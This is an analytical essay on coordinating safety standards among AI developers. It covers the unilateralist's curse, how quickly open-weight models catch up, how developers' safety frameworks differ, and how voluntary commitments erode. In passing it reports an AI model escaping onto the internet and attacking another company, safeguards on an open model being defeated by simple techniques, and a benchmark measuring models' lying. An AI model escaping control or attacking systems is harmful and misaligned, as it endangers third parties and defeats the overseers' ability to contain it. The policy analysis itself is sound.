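Well-meaning developers can also cause harm by misjudging whether something is a good idea. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All the members want what is best for the world, and each goes ahead if their independent estimate of the step's value is above zero. Although their errors average out to zero, the step happens if even one member favours it, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate. In a larger group, the highest estimate is usually further above the true value.

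Suppose the step's true value is −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With 16% as *p* in the formula above, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

The paper's clearest historical case is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there in the nineteenth century could have introduced them, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859, expecting little harm. In the same way, if five developers hold similar capable models and four consider publishing the weights too dangerous, the fifth can still publish, and the restraint of the other four then protects nobody.

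Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Members of a group can share their evidence or agree to follow a majority vote. Someone about to act alone should also ask why nobody else has, and go ahead only if their estimate exceeds a threshold that rises with the size of the group. In the paper's worked example, where the true value varies as much as the errors in estimating it, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. American microbiologists took a more formal approach in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could settle the safety questions together. They agreed guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

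Deferring to the law is another remedy, but it works less well across borders. If every developer obeys its own government, the most optimistic government is the most likely to allow the step, so the same problem arises among countries. The opposite problem arises where any member can block a step, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify, because the most pessimistic member then decides.

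The usual objection to the unilateralist's curse, made in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that history owes a lot to people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse pushed them towards a better balance. The objection seems weaker for model weights, because a published model cannot be withdrawn, whereas a scientist's mistaken theory can be corrected later. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues more narrowly that the curse afflicts only agents who take their own estimates at face value. Developers have a reason to do so if they also want to sell their models.

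### Why a weakest-link good is different

Economists study a similar-looking problem and reach a more hopeful conclusion. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes public goods for which everybody gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. For example, if farmers on a low island each maintain one stretch of the sea wall, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are.

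People usually contribute too little to a public good because each hopes to rely on the others. Hirshleifer showed that this shortfall is much milder in the weakest-link case. A farmer who neglects one stretch of the dike floods the whole island, including their own fields, and no neighbour can make up for it by building higher elsewhere. The shortfall is worse for a "best-shot" good, where only the largest contribution counts and everyone can wait for somebody else to make it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions on people who contributed in turn and strongly confirmed them.

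The farmers know what a solid wall looks like and only have to decide whether to pay for it. Under the unilateralist's curse, everyone is willing to pay for safety, but they disagree about whether a step is dangerous. Making a developer bear the full cost of an accident would give it a reason to pay for precautions it knows are needed, but would do little to deter one that sincerely believes its model is harmless.

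AI safety also differs from a pure weakest-link good, in which no one gains by doing more than the weakest contributor. A developer that lowers its own chance of failure always lowers the total risk a little, by an amount that depends on the other developers. If one of six developers reduces its risk from 5% to 1% while the rest stay at 5%, the chance of at least one failure falls by 3.1 percentage points. If the rest are at 30%, it falls by only 0.7 points. A developer therefore has less reason to reduce its own risk when the others are less careful, even if it has no interest in coming first.

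### Each project as a draw from an urn

Some people who favour a single project picture an urn that contains every AI a project might build. Some of these AIs would do what people intend and others would not, and nobody can reliably tell them apart from the outside. Each project that trains a powerful AI draws one from the urn. If a single bad draw could be catastrophic, it is sensible to draw rarely and inspect each result closely. The project could then use the good AIs for alignment research, which would improve the contents of the urn before the next draw.

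This argument assumes that a bad AI can do harm that good AIs can't prevent. Its supporters think attack is easier than defence, since humans are fragile and an attacker may have to succeed only once. On that view, an aligned AI that arrives three months before a misaligned one gives little protection. The argument applies even if developers agree and aren't racing, whereas the unilateralist's curse depends on disagreement.

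One reply is that a single project can also take the same risk repeatedly. If it trains twenty powerful models one after another, each with an independent 5% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad model is 64%, the same as if twenty projects trained one each. Merging developers helps if the merged project trains fewer dangerous models or learns more from each one before training the next, and it is more likely to do both when no competitor is about to overtake it. But it would have no rivals whose different methods might expose its mistakes, or whose AI could help if its own went wrong.

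Suppose a single project has a 5% chance of building a bad AI, which nothing could then stop. Six projects with the same individual risk have a 26% chance of building at least one, but the other projects' AIs might contain it. The six are safer overall than one only if containment works more than about 81% of the time. That threshold is about 50% for two projects and 92% for twenty, so preferring twenty projects to one requires much more confidence in containment than preferring two. Nobody has measured how often containment would work, and the rate may fall as AIs become better at designing weapons.

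Another reply is that one careful developer might discover a safety method that everybody can use. More developers make more attempts, and only one has to succeed. Suppose each developer has a 5% risk of failing and a 20% chance of finding a method that cuts everyone's risk to 1%. With six developers, there is a 74% chance that at least one finds it. The chance that at least one developer fails is then about 11%, compared with 26% if no method could be found, but a single project with the same 20% chance would face a risk of only 4.2%. If each developer instead has a 50% chance of finding a method that cuts the risk to 0.1%, six developers are safer than one, with a 1% chance of any failure compared with 2.6%. The reply therefore holds if several developers could each find a nearly complete solution, but not if progress is partial.

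It also assumes that the discoverer shares the method. A safety method of this kind is close to what Hirshleifer called a best-shot good, the type that voluntary effort supplies worst, and sharing it could mean giving valuable training secrets to competitors. A developer might be more willing to publish evidence of a danger, such as a demonstration that ordinary training methods produce deceptive models, which would give every other developer a reason to check its own models.

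### How many developers can reach a dangerous capability

The relevant *n* is the number of developers able to build something dangerous. It may start at three, the current leaders, but it grows as others catch up, and there are many of them. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counted four substantial providers of closed models and described the open-weight market as far more crowded.

The lag between the leaders and the best open-weight models roughly indicates how soon *n* grows. Raschka measures it from the date when the first closed model to score as high on a broad index went on public sale. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model had matched its score. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI,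 using its own scale, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

Open-weight models seem to trail further in hacking, where the danger is more immediate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with earlier closed models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, some of which require a model to attack a simulated company network without human help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the gap has since stayed about the same while both open and closed models have become better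 at hacking.

The estimated lag between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with secret ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. These comparisons also start from the day a closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their staff may have worked with a dangerous ability for longer than the published lag suggests.

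Followers can catch up faster through distillation, in which they send a stronger model large numbers of tasks and train their own model to produce similar answers. The answers serve as worked examples of skills that the leader paid to develop, but they do not include the filters and monitoring that the leader runs around its model. Distillation could also pass on some of the stronger model's errors, which would make the two models' failures more likely to coincide.

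People disagree about how much ability distillation transfers. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes the claim in an April White House memorandum that unauthorised distillation gives foreign developers models that look comparable on selected tests but lack the original's full performance. Lebovic replies that this had recently stopped being reliably true, citing the example of the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model. If Lebovic is right, a leader that sells access to its best model also helps increase *n*.

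Training across many owners' machines could add developers in another way. Large training runs normally take place in data centres, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results over fast connections. An organiser can instead link machines from many owners over the ordinary internet. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites combine their changes only occasionally, which greatly reduces the traffic. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, this way on machines from 30 providers across three continents. Later runs have been larger, but Amazon's Ergo, with about 1.1 trillion parameters, is roughly 110 times the size of INTELLECT-1.

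Such a run still counts as one developer, but the method allows organisations without a data centre to become developers. An inspector could not find the run by looking for one enormous building, and no single owner could stop it by withdrawing.

### How long the leaders' standard lasts

If only the leading developers keep a safety standard, it covers a dangerous ability only until a developer outside the agreement reaches that ability too. In hacking, that recently took about five months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which also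 had strong abilities of this kind.

As a precaution, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners controlled access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Axios also reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Even so, the company's description, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected. A developer can therefore cross a capability threshold before it has prepared the necessary safeguards.

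Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI likewise found that the safeguards on earlier open-weight models hardly hindered its tests. AISI adds that once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor or ban users.

Two developers thus faced much the same danger, but one restricted access for months and the other for two weeks. Commercial motives were also involved, so this is not a pure case of the unilateralist's curse, but the developer less worried about publication still decided when everyone would have the ability.

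The leaders' restraint still gains time, which AISI describes as a window for defenders to prepare. How much this helps depends on how fast defenders can work. If followers need five months to catch up and defenders need a year, people remain exposed for seven months, and a stricter standard among the leaders alone does not shorten that period. Epoch AI's collection of studies, *Open-weight models*, includes an example from October. Firefox's programmers had published security fixes that users had not yet received, and GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

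If the leaders slow down and the followers do not, the lag shrinks and the window gets shorter. Followers that depend on distillation would also slow down, since they would have less to copy, but those that do their own research might not.

Government oversight can have the same gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary reviews covered the hacking risks of certain closed frontier models but apparently not those of open ones. The same article's case for openness is that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. That argument is stronger for software than for biology. Defenders can use a model to find and repair a software flaw within days, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer to develop and distribute,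 so a five-month lead would protect far fewer people.

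## Why developers find it hard to agree on one standard

A standard that covers only the leading developers protects people for a few months, so a common standard would have to bind everyone who might build a dangerous model. No such standard exists, and competition is only part of the reason. Even if all developers wanted one, they would still have to agree on six questions that they now answer differently: which dangers the standard covers, what level of ability triggers it, how to test for that ability, which safeguards to require, who judges the results, and what happens when a model fails.

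### What a standard has to settle

Developers disagree first about which dangers to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers harmful manipulation, in which a model systematically changes what people believe and do when the stakes are high. OpenAI once tracked persuasion but dropped it in 2025 because it did not meet the company's criteria, one of which is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Google DeepMind also expects manipulation to cause harm slowly, but kept it on its list and asked for less costly security. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for hacking,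 although Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

Developers that agree on a danger can still measure it against different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best models of 2023. A model that adds little to what a 2023 chatbot offered could therefore look harmless against the 2023 baseline but dangerous against either of the others.

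People can also interpret the same threshold differently. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet through an unknown software flaw and attacked another company. OpenAI's highest level for hacking, Critical, applies to a model that can exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the escape did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI had rated its newest public model one level lower, at High. It first declared a model Critical on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* gave Astra that rating.

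In all three companies, insiders make the final judgment. OpenAI's leaders decide with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report either if the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests a review. Google DeepMind gives the decision to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's framework, calls the framework's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgment.

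### One danger under several sets of rules

The frameworks differ widely, for example on AI that automates AI research. If models did most of the work of improving models, new dangers could appear faster than people could test for them. The three leading developers all have thresholds for this kind of automation.

| Developer and level | Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace its whole research staff at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work for AI to check, alignment assessments, and a risk report with outside review |
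| OpenAI, High | Equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
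| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" improving AI at Google, at similar cost | Security level 4, which the whole field would have to adopt, and the same safety case |

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. The security levels come from the research organisation RAND and describe how strong an attacker a developer could stop from stealing its model weights. Anthropic also recommends roughly level 4 for the whole industry at this threshold, but it does not promise to reach that level alone.

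Suppose automation triples the speed of AI progress at every company for a year, but no model can yet replace a whole research staff. Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, because progress has more than doubled, and Google DeepMind would probably have crossed its lower one. OpenAI would not have reached the fivefold speed that would make its model Critical, so it could keep High-level security unless the model counts as a superhuman research scientist.

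If progress then becomes five times as fast and stays there, OpenAI has to halt. Google DeepMind may continue training if its security is adequate, because it requires the safety case only for release and high-risk internal use. Anthropic has promised to delay only in circumstances that depend on its competitors. OpenAI's speed threshold is therefore the last to be reached, but its response is the most drastic, so it is hard to say which company is strictest.

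The thresholds also depend on whether a company measures the speed of progress or AI's contribution to it. Suppose the easy discoveries run out, so that human researchers alone would advance at 40% of the old pace, but AI multiplies their output by 2.5. Progress would then continue at the old speed. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not count this as crossing its threshold, since the trend might continue. OpenAI might well count it as High, because that level concerns how much help researchers receive.

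A forum critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI never defines "superhuman research-scientist", even though models already beat people at some narrow tasks. It also points out that in the published safety report for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, self-improvement was the only tracked danger with no outside evaluator, while biology had two and hacking had three. Outsiders would struggle to measure this danger anyway, because much of the evidence is how fast a company's own research is moving.

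Other developers divide up the subject differently. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* names three areas of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. It has no separate area for AI research, so a rule about AI research would have to come under loss of control, which Meta added in its latest revision. In its earlier framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company could not reduce.

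xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set no threshold for automated AI research. Its main numerical test for loss of control allowed release if a model lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise treat as true.

In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which lists "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" among seven dangers. It sorts results into green, yellow and red zones, and a red result calls for suspending development, deployment or both. This suspension resembles OpenAI's halt, but the laboratory's rules do not bind Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

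### Where the differences come from

Some differences are honest disagreements about risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can look at the same evidence on manipulation and disagree about whether slow harm belongs in a framework for catastrophes. Better evidence might settle such disputes, but commercial interests would still make it hard to agree on one standard.

A developer cannot monitor users once its model's weights are public, so a standard that required monitoring of every user would in effect ban open release. A standard that looked only at the model's own behaviour would treat open and closed developers alike, but it would give the closed ones no credit for their filters. Closed developers therefore have an obvious reason to prefer the first standard, and open developers the second. Google DeepMind, which releases both open and closed models, allows itself to accept weaker security when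 it judges that the benefits of publishing weights outweigh the risks.

The same safeguard can also burden one developer more than another. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. A developer with plenty of chips can spare that much, but one that is short of chips would have to serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments, and might reasonably ask for a rule that requires less computing power.

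The law also makes agreement harder. In addition to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI (2026) introduced a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. This second document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the *Preparedness Framework*. The threshold for a catastrophe also differs between the *Preparedness Framework*, which covers death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Californian law, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

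### A strict standard for a few or a weak one for all

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, disagree only about how strict a standard should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. A will accept nothing above 2, B nothing above 5 and C nothing above 9. If all three have to agree, the standard will be 2. A would reject a standard of 5, and both A and B would reject a standard of 9.

To compare these outcomes, suppose a developer working at strictness *s* has a (10 − *s*)% chance of a serious failure each year. A developer outside the agreement works at strictness 1, so its chance is 9%. The results below assume that failures are independent.

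| Arrangement | Risk for A | Risk for B | Risk for C | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 9% | 9% | 9% | 24.6% |
| Standard of 2, all sign | 8% | 8% | 8% | 22.1% |
| Standard of 5, A stays out | 9% | 5% | 5% | 17.9% |
| Standard of 9, only C signs | 9% | 9% | 1% | 18.0% |
| Each works at its own limit | 8% | 5% | 1% | 13.5% |

With these numbers, a standard of 5 without A is better than a standard of 2 with everyone. But this assumes that A behaves no worse when its rivals slow down. A might take their customers and hurry to build on its lead. If A's own risk rises above about 13.7%, the standard of 2 is safer. B might also accept 5 only if A is bound too, in which case the agreement between B and C collapses.

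C could try to make a stricter standard cheaper for A by giving away its tests and security tools. If A then agreed to a standard of 4, all three could sign it. The chance of at least one failure would fall to 16.9%, lower than with a standard of 5 that excludes A.

The last row of the table is better still, but it requires B and C to accept heavier duties than A. They may refuse, since a developer's limit is what it would accept if its rivals were bound too. A government could impose 5 on all three, but only within its own jurisdiction.

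Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) describe the same trade-off between countries in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?*. They ask whether one international body or many should govern AI, which is a separate question from how many developers build it. Drawing on the history of other international regimes, they argue that strict rules tend to reduce participation and that wide participation tends to weaken the rules, which they call a dilemma between breadth and depth. One of their examples is the 2015 Paris climate agreement, whose negotiators kept binding duties to a minimum so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

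Real standards differ in more than strictness. This makes the bargaining harder to follow, but it gives the parties something to trade. For example, OpenAI might accept an earlier trigger for automated research if Anthropic accepted a firmer duty to stop. If standards differed only in strictness, every gain for C would be a concession by A.

### What developers and governments have agreed so far

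The widest agreement among developers set few specific requirements. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But every company chose its own thresholds. OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) reported the company's progress by citing a framework it had first published in December 2023, before the Seoul summit.

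Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was among the original signatories, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were not. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the published frameworks shared features such as conditions for halting development and plans for testing, but that each policy was unique.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes technical reports on thresholds, testing and security, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This helps companies use the same words for the same things and may lead them to similar methods, but the Forum does not require any member to adopt a particular threshold. None of the six members is Chinese, and xAI is not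 a member.

The European Union has gone further in specifying what a standard should cover. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code also sets rules on outside evaluation, security and incident reports, but developers still define their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

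California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk but sets no capability threshold and prescribes no specific safeguards. A company that breaks its own published rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A company that writes weak rules and follows them is much less likely to be fined, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. Governments made an existing practice mandatory, but California left most of the differences between company frameworks in place.

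OpenAI made a new attempt on 30 November 2026 with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits, changing over time, on how capable AI may become compared with people. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first check would examine how well people can monitor a model. One proposed measure of progress is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

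According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has not specified the first threshold or the evidence that would pass the monitoring check. A perplexity score would not settle whether monitoring was adequate either. In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a shared measure would at least let developers argue about the same number. But OpenAI has not settled the details that its rivals are most likely to disagree on.

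### How far apart the developers are

Two independent ratings from December 2025 tried to measure the differences. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence for its *AI Safety Index* on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. A panel of eight experts then graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba a D−.

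*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used only the published documents to score twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or specified the capability level at which it would pause development.

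Both ratings depend heavily on what a company discloses. A careful developer that publishes little will score badly, while a company with an excellent document may score well without following it. The scores also predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks, so they may not reflect the current ranking. These limitations do not account as easily for the wide spread in scores, especially as even the best framework met only about a third of the criteria.

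Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. The highest score any company actually received was 35%, so different companies must be ahead on different criteria.

### Whether variety helps while the science is young

That result supports the main argument against fixing one standard now. Nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best, so developers may benefit from trying several and copying what succeeds. They already do this to some extent. OpenAI's 2025 framework acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta helped shape its criteria for choosing which dangers to cover.

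A fixed standard might also have preserved early mistakes. Anthropic originally required a full assessment at least every three months, but extended the interval to six after finding that frequent tests took up time its teams could have spent improving the methods. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026 and admits that the threshold has been hard to define. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly treats safety cases as a distant goal, because each new level of capability makes AI systems behave in ways that are hard to predict. Aviation and nuclear engineers can produce more rigorous safety cases.

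Companies can learn from different approaches to safety only if they can compare the results. When one developer measures a model against tools from 2021 and another against models from 2023, their findings do not show whose safeguards worked better. Companies also have little reason to publicise their failures. While they experiment, the public bears the risk of the weakest approach.

The case for variety is therefore much stronger for safeguards than for measurement. Developers could use the same baselines, run a shared set of tests and report incidents in one format while still protecting their models in different ways. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting in September 2026. Such an agreement would commit a reluctant developer to less than a common duty to halt would, and it would produce the evidence needed to set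 a threshold later.

Even if developers used common measurements, someone would still have to decide whether each developer's safeguards were adequate. Anthropic now asks for "a strong argument" that a model is safe instead of a fixed list of controls, and it concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are good enough. Developers could then use different methods and be judged by the same third parties, but they would first have to agree on who those third parties should be.

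## Why agreed standards erode, and what holds them in place

Even if developers agreed on a standard and on who should judge them, they would have to keep to it while competing with each other, and a company can drift from a standard without openly breaking it.

Suppose companies A and B both promise to test each new frontier model for biological danger for eight weeks before release. B tests its next model for three weeks and sells it as a "preview", which B says is not a release. A has a similar model with five weeks of tests to go, and its customers are starting to leave. A could keep its promise and accept the loss. It could decide that its model is only an update of an older one, so the eight weeks do not apply. Or it could change the promise to four weeks and explain that automation has made the tests faster. If A chooses the last option, B will plan its next model knowing that its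 rival tests for four weeks instead of eight, and neither company will have admitted breaking a rule.

A's explanation may be true, because tests do get faster and companies often write their first rules badly. But relaxing a rule just before it would have delayed a release is more suspicious than relaxing it when nothing is at stake. The explanation is more credible if the company publishes evidence that the shorter procedure finds as many problems as the longer one did.

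### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires for a particular danger if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim to be more protective. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

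There is a reasonable case for the clause. OpenAI's filters against helping with a certain kind of attack protect fewer people if anyone can download a model that helps with it, and announcing a change is better than making it quietly. Critics objected as soon as the framework came out, and Fortune (2025) reported their complaints about the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

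The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because it compares each change with a world that has already become more dangerous. Suppose a careless rival's model creates a 10% yearly chance of a severe attack. If OpenAI relaxes its filters and adds half a percentage point, it can fairly call the increase small. If four other developers reason the same way, the five together add about 2.5 points. The duty to stay stricter than the rival also allows a large drop in strictness. On a scale from 0 to 10, a developer at 8 whose rival releases at 3 could go down to 4.

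Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Whenever its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may summarise or redact it, so outsiders may not learn how much that risk influenced the decision.

Anthropic promised more in its 2025 safety policy than in its 2026 one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is presented as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but the commitment otherwise applied whatever competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from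 what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, the company will publish risk reports and keep protections at least as strong as its present ones against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Its promises to delay a model that has passed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while its lead lasts |
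| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Close competitors, at least one of them careless | No promise to delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause |

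The situation in the last row most resembles the present, because the leading developers are close together and it would be hard to show that all of them have strong safety arguments. Anthropic does not list this situation, but it follows from the others.

Anthropic says it made the change because a careful developer that paused alone would let careless ones set the pace and would lose its own ability to do safety research. In Gan's model, one developer slowing down alone achieved about a quarter of what a common rule would. This only partly supports Anthropic's argument, since a quarter is still worth having. GovAI notes that some of the current recommendations to the industry were once Anthropic's own commitments, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

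Anthropic rewrote its promise before any rival had forced it to. It says it had not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it would have to pause while others carried on. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, it reported that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automated research. That timing is consistent with erosion, but also with Anthropic realising that it had promised something it could not deliver. Revisions since then have both tightened and loosened the policy. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. In July it narrowed its guarantee of a completely unredacted copy of each risk report from all regular staff to at least 200 employees.

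Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects on the two companies' promises. OpenAI's full safeguards apply until it can confirm that a rival has gone without them, whereas Anthropic has to delay only when it has good evidence about its rivals, and may otherwise continue. Better information about competitors would require Anthropic to delay more often, but might also give OpenAI grounds to relax its safeguards.

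### Late reports and shorter tests

Developers have also fallen short of promises that did not mention competitors. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it published no safety report. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short report about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

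OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. A day later, OpenAI announced its new framework and promised to publish its findings with each frontier release. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework, and in July it released Grok 4 without a report. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published both the framework and the report in August.

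Shorter testing is harder to document, because outsiders seldom see the schedule. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to test OpenAI's latest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both accounts could be true, because an automated test can replace weeks of routine work without giving people time to notice a danger that nobody had thought of.

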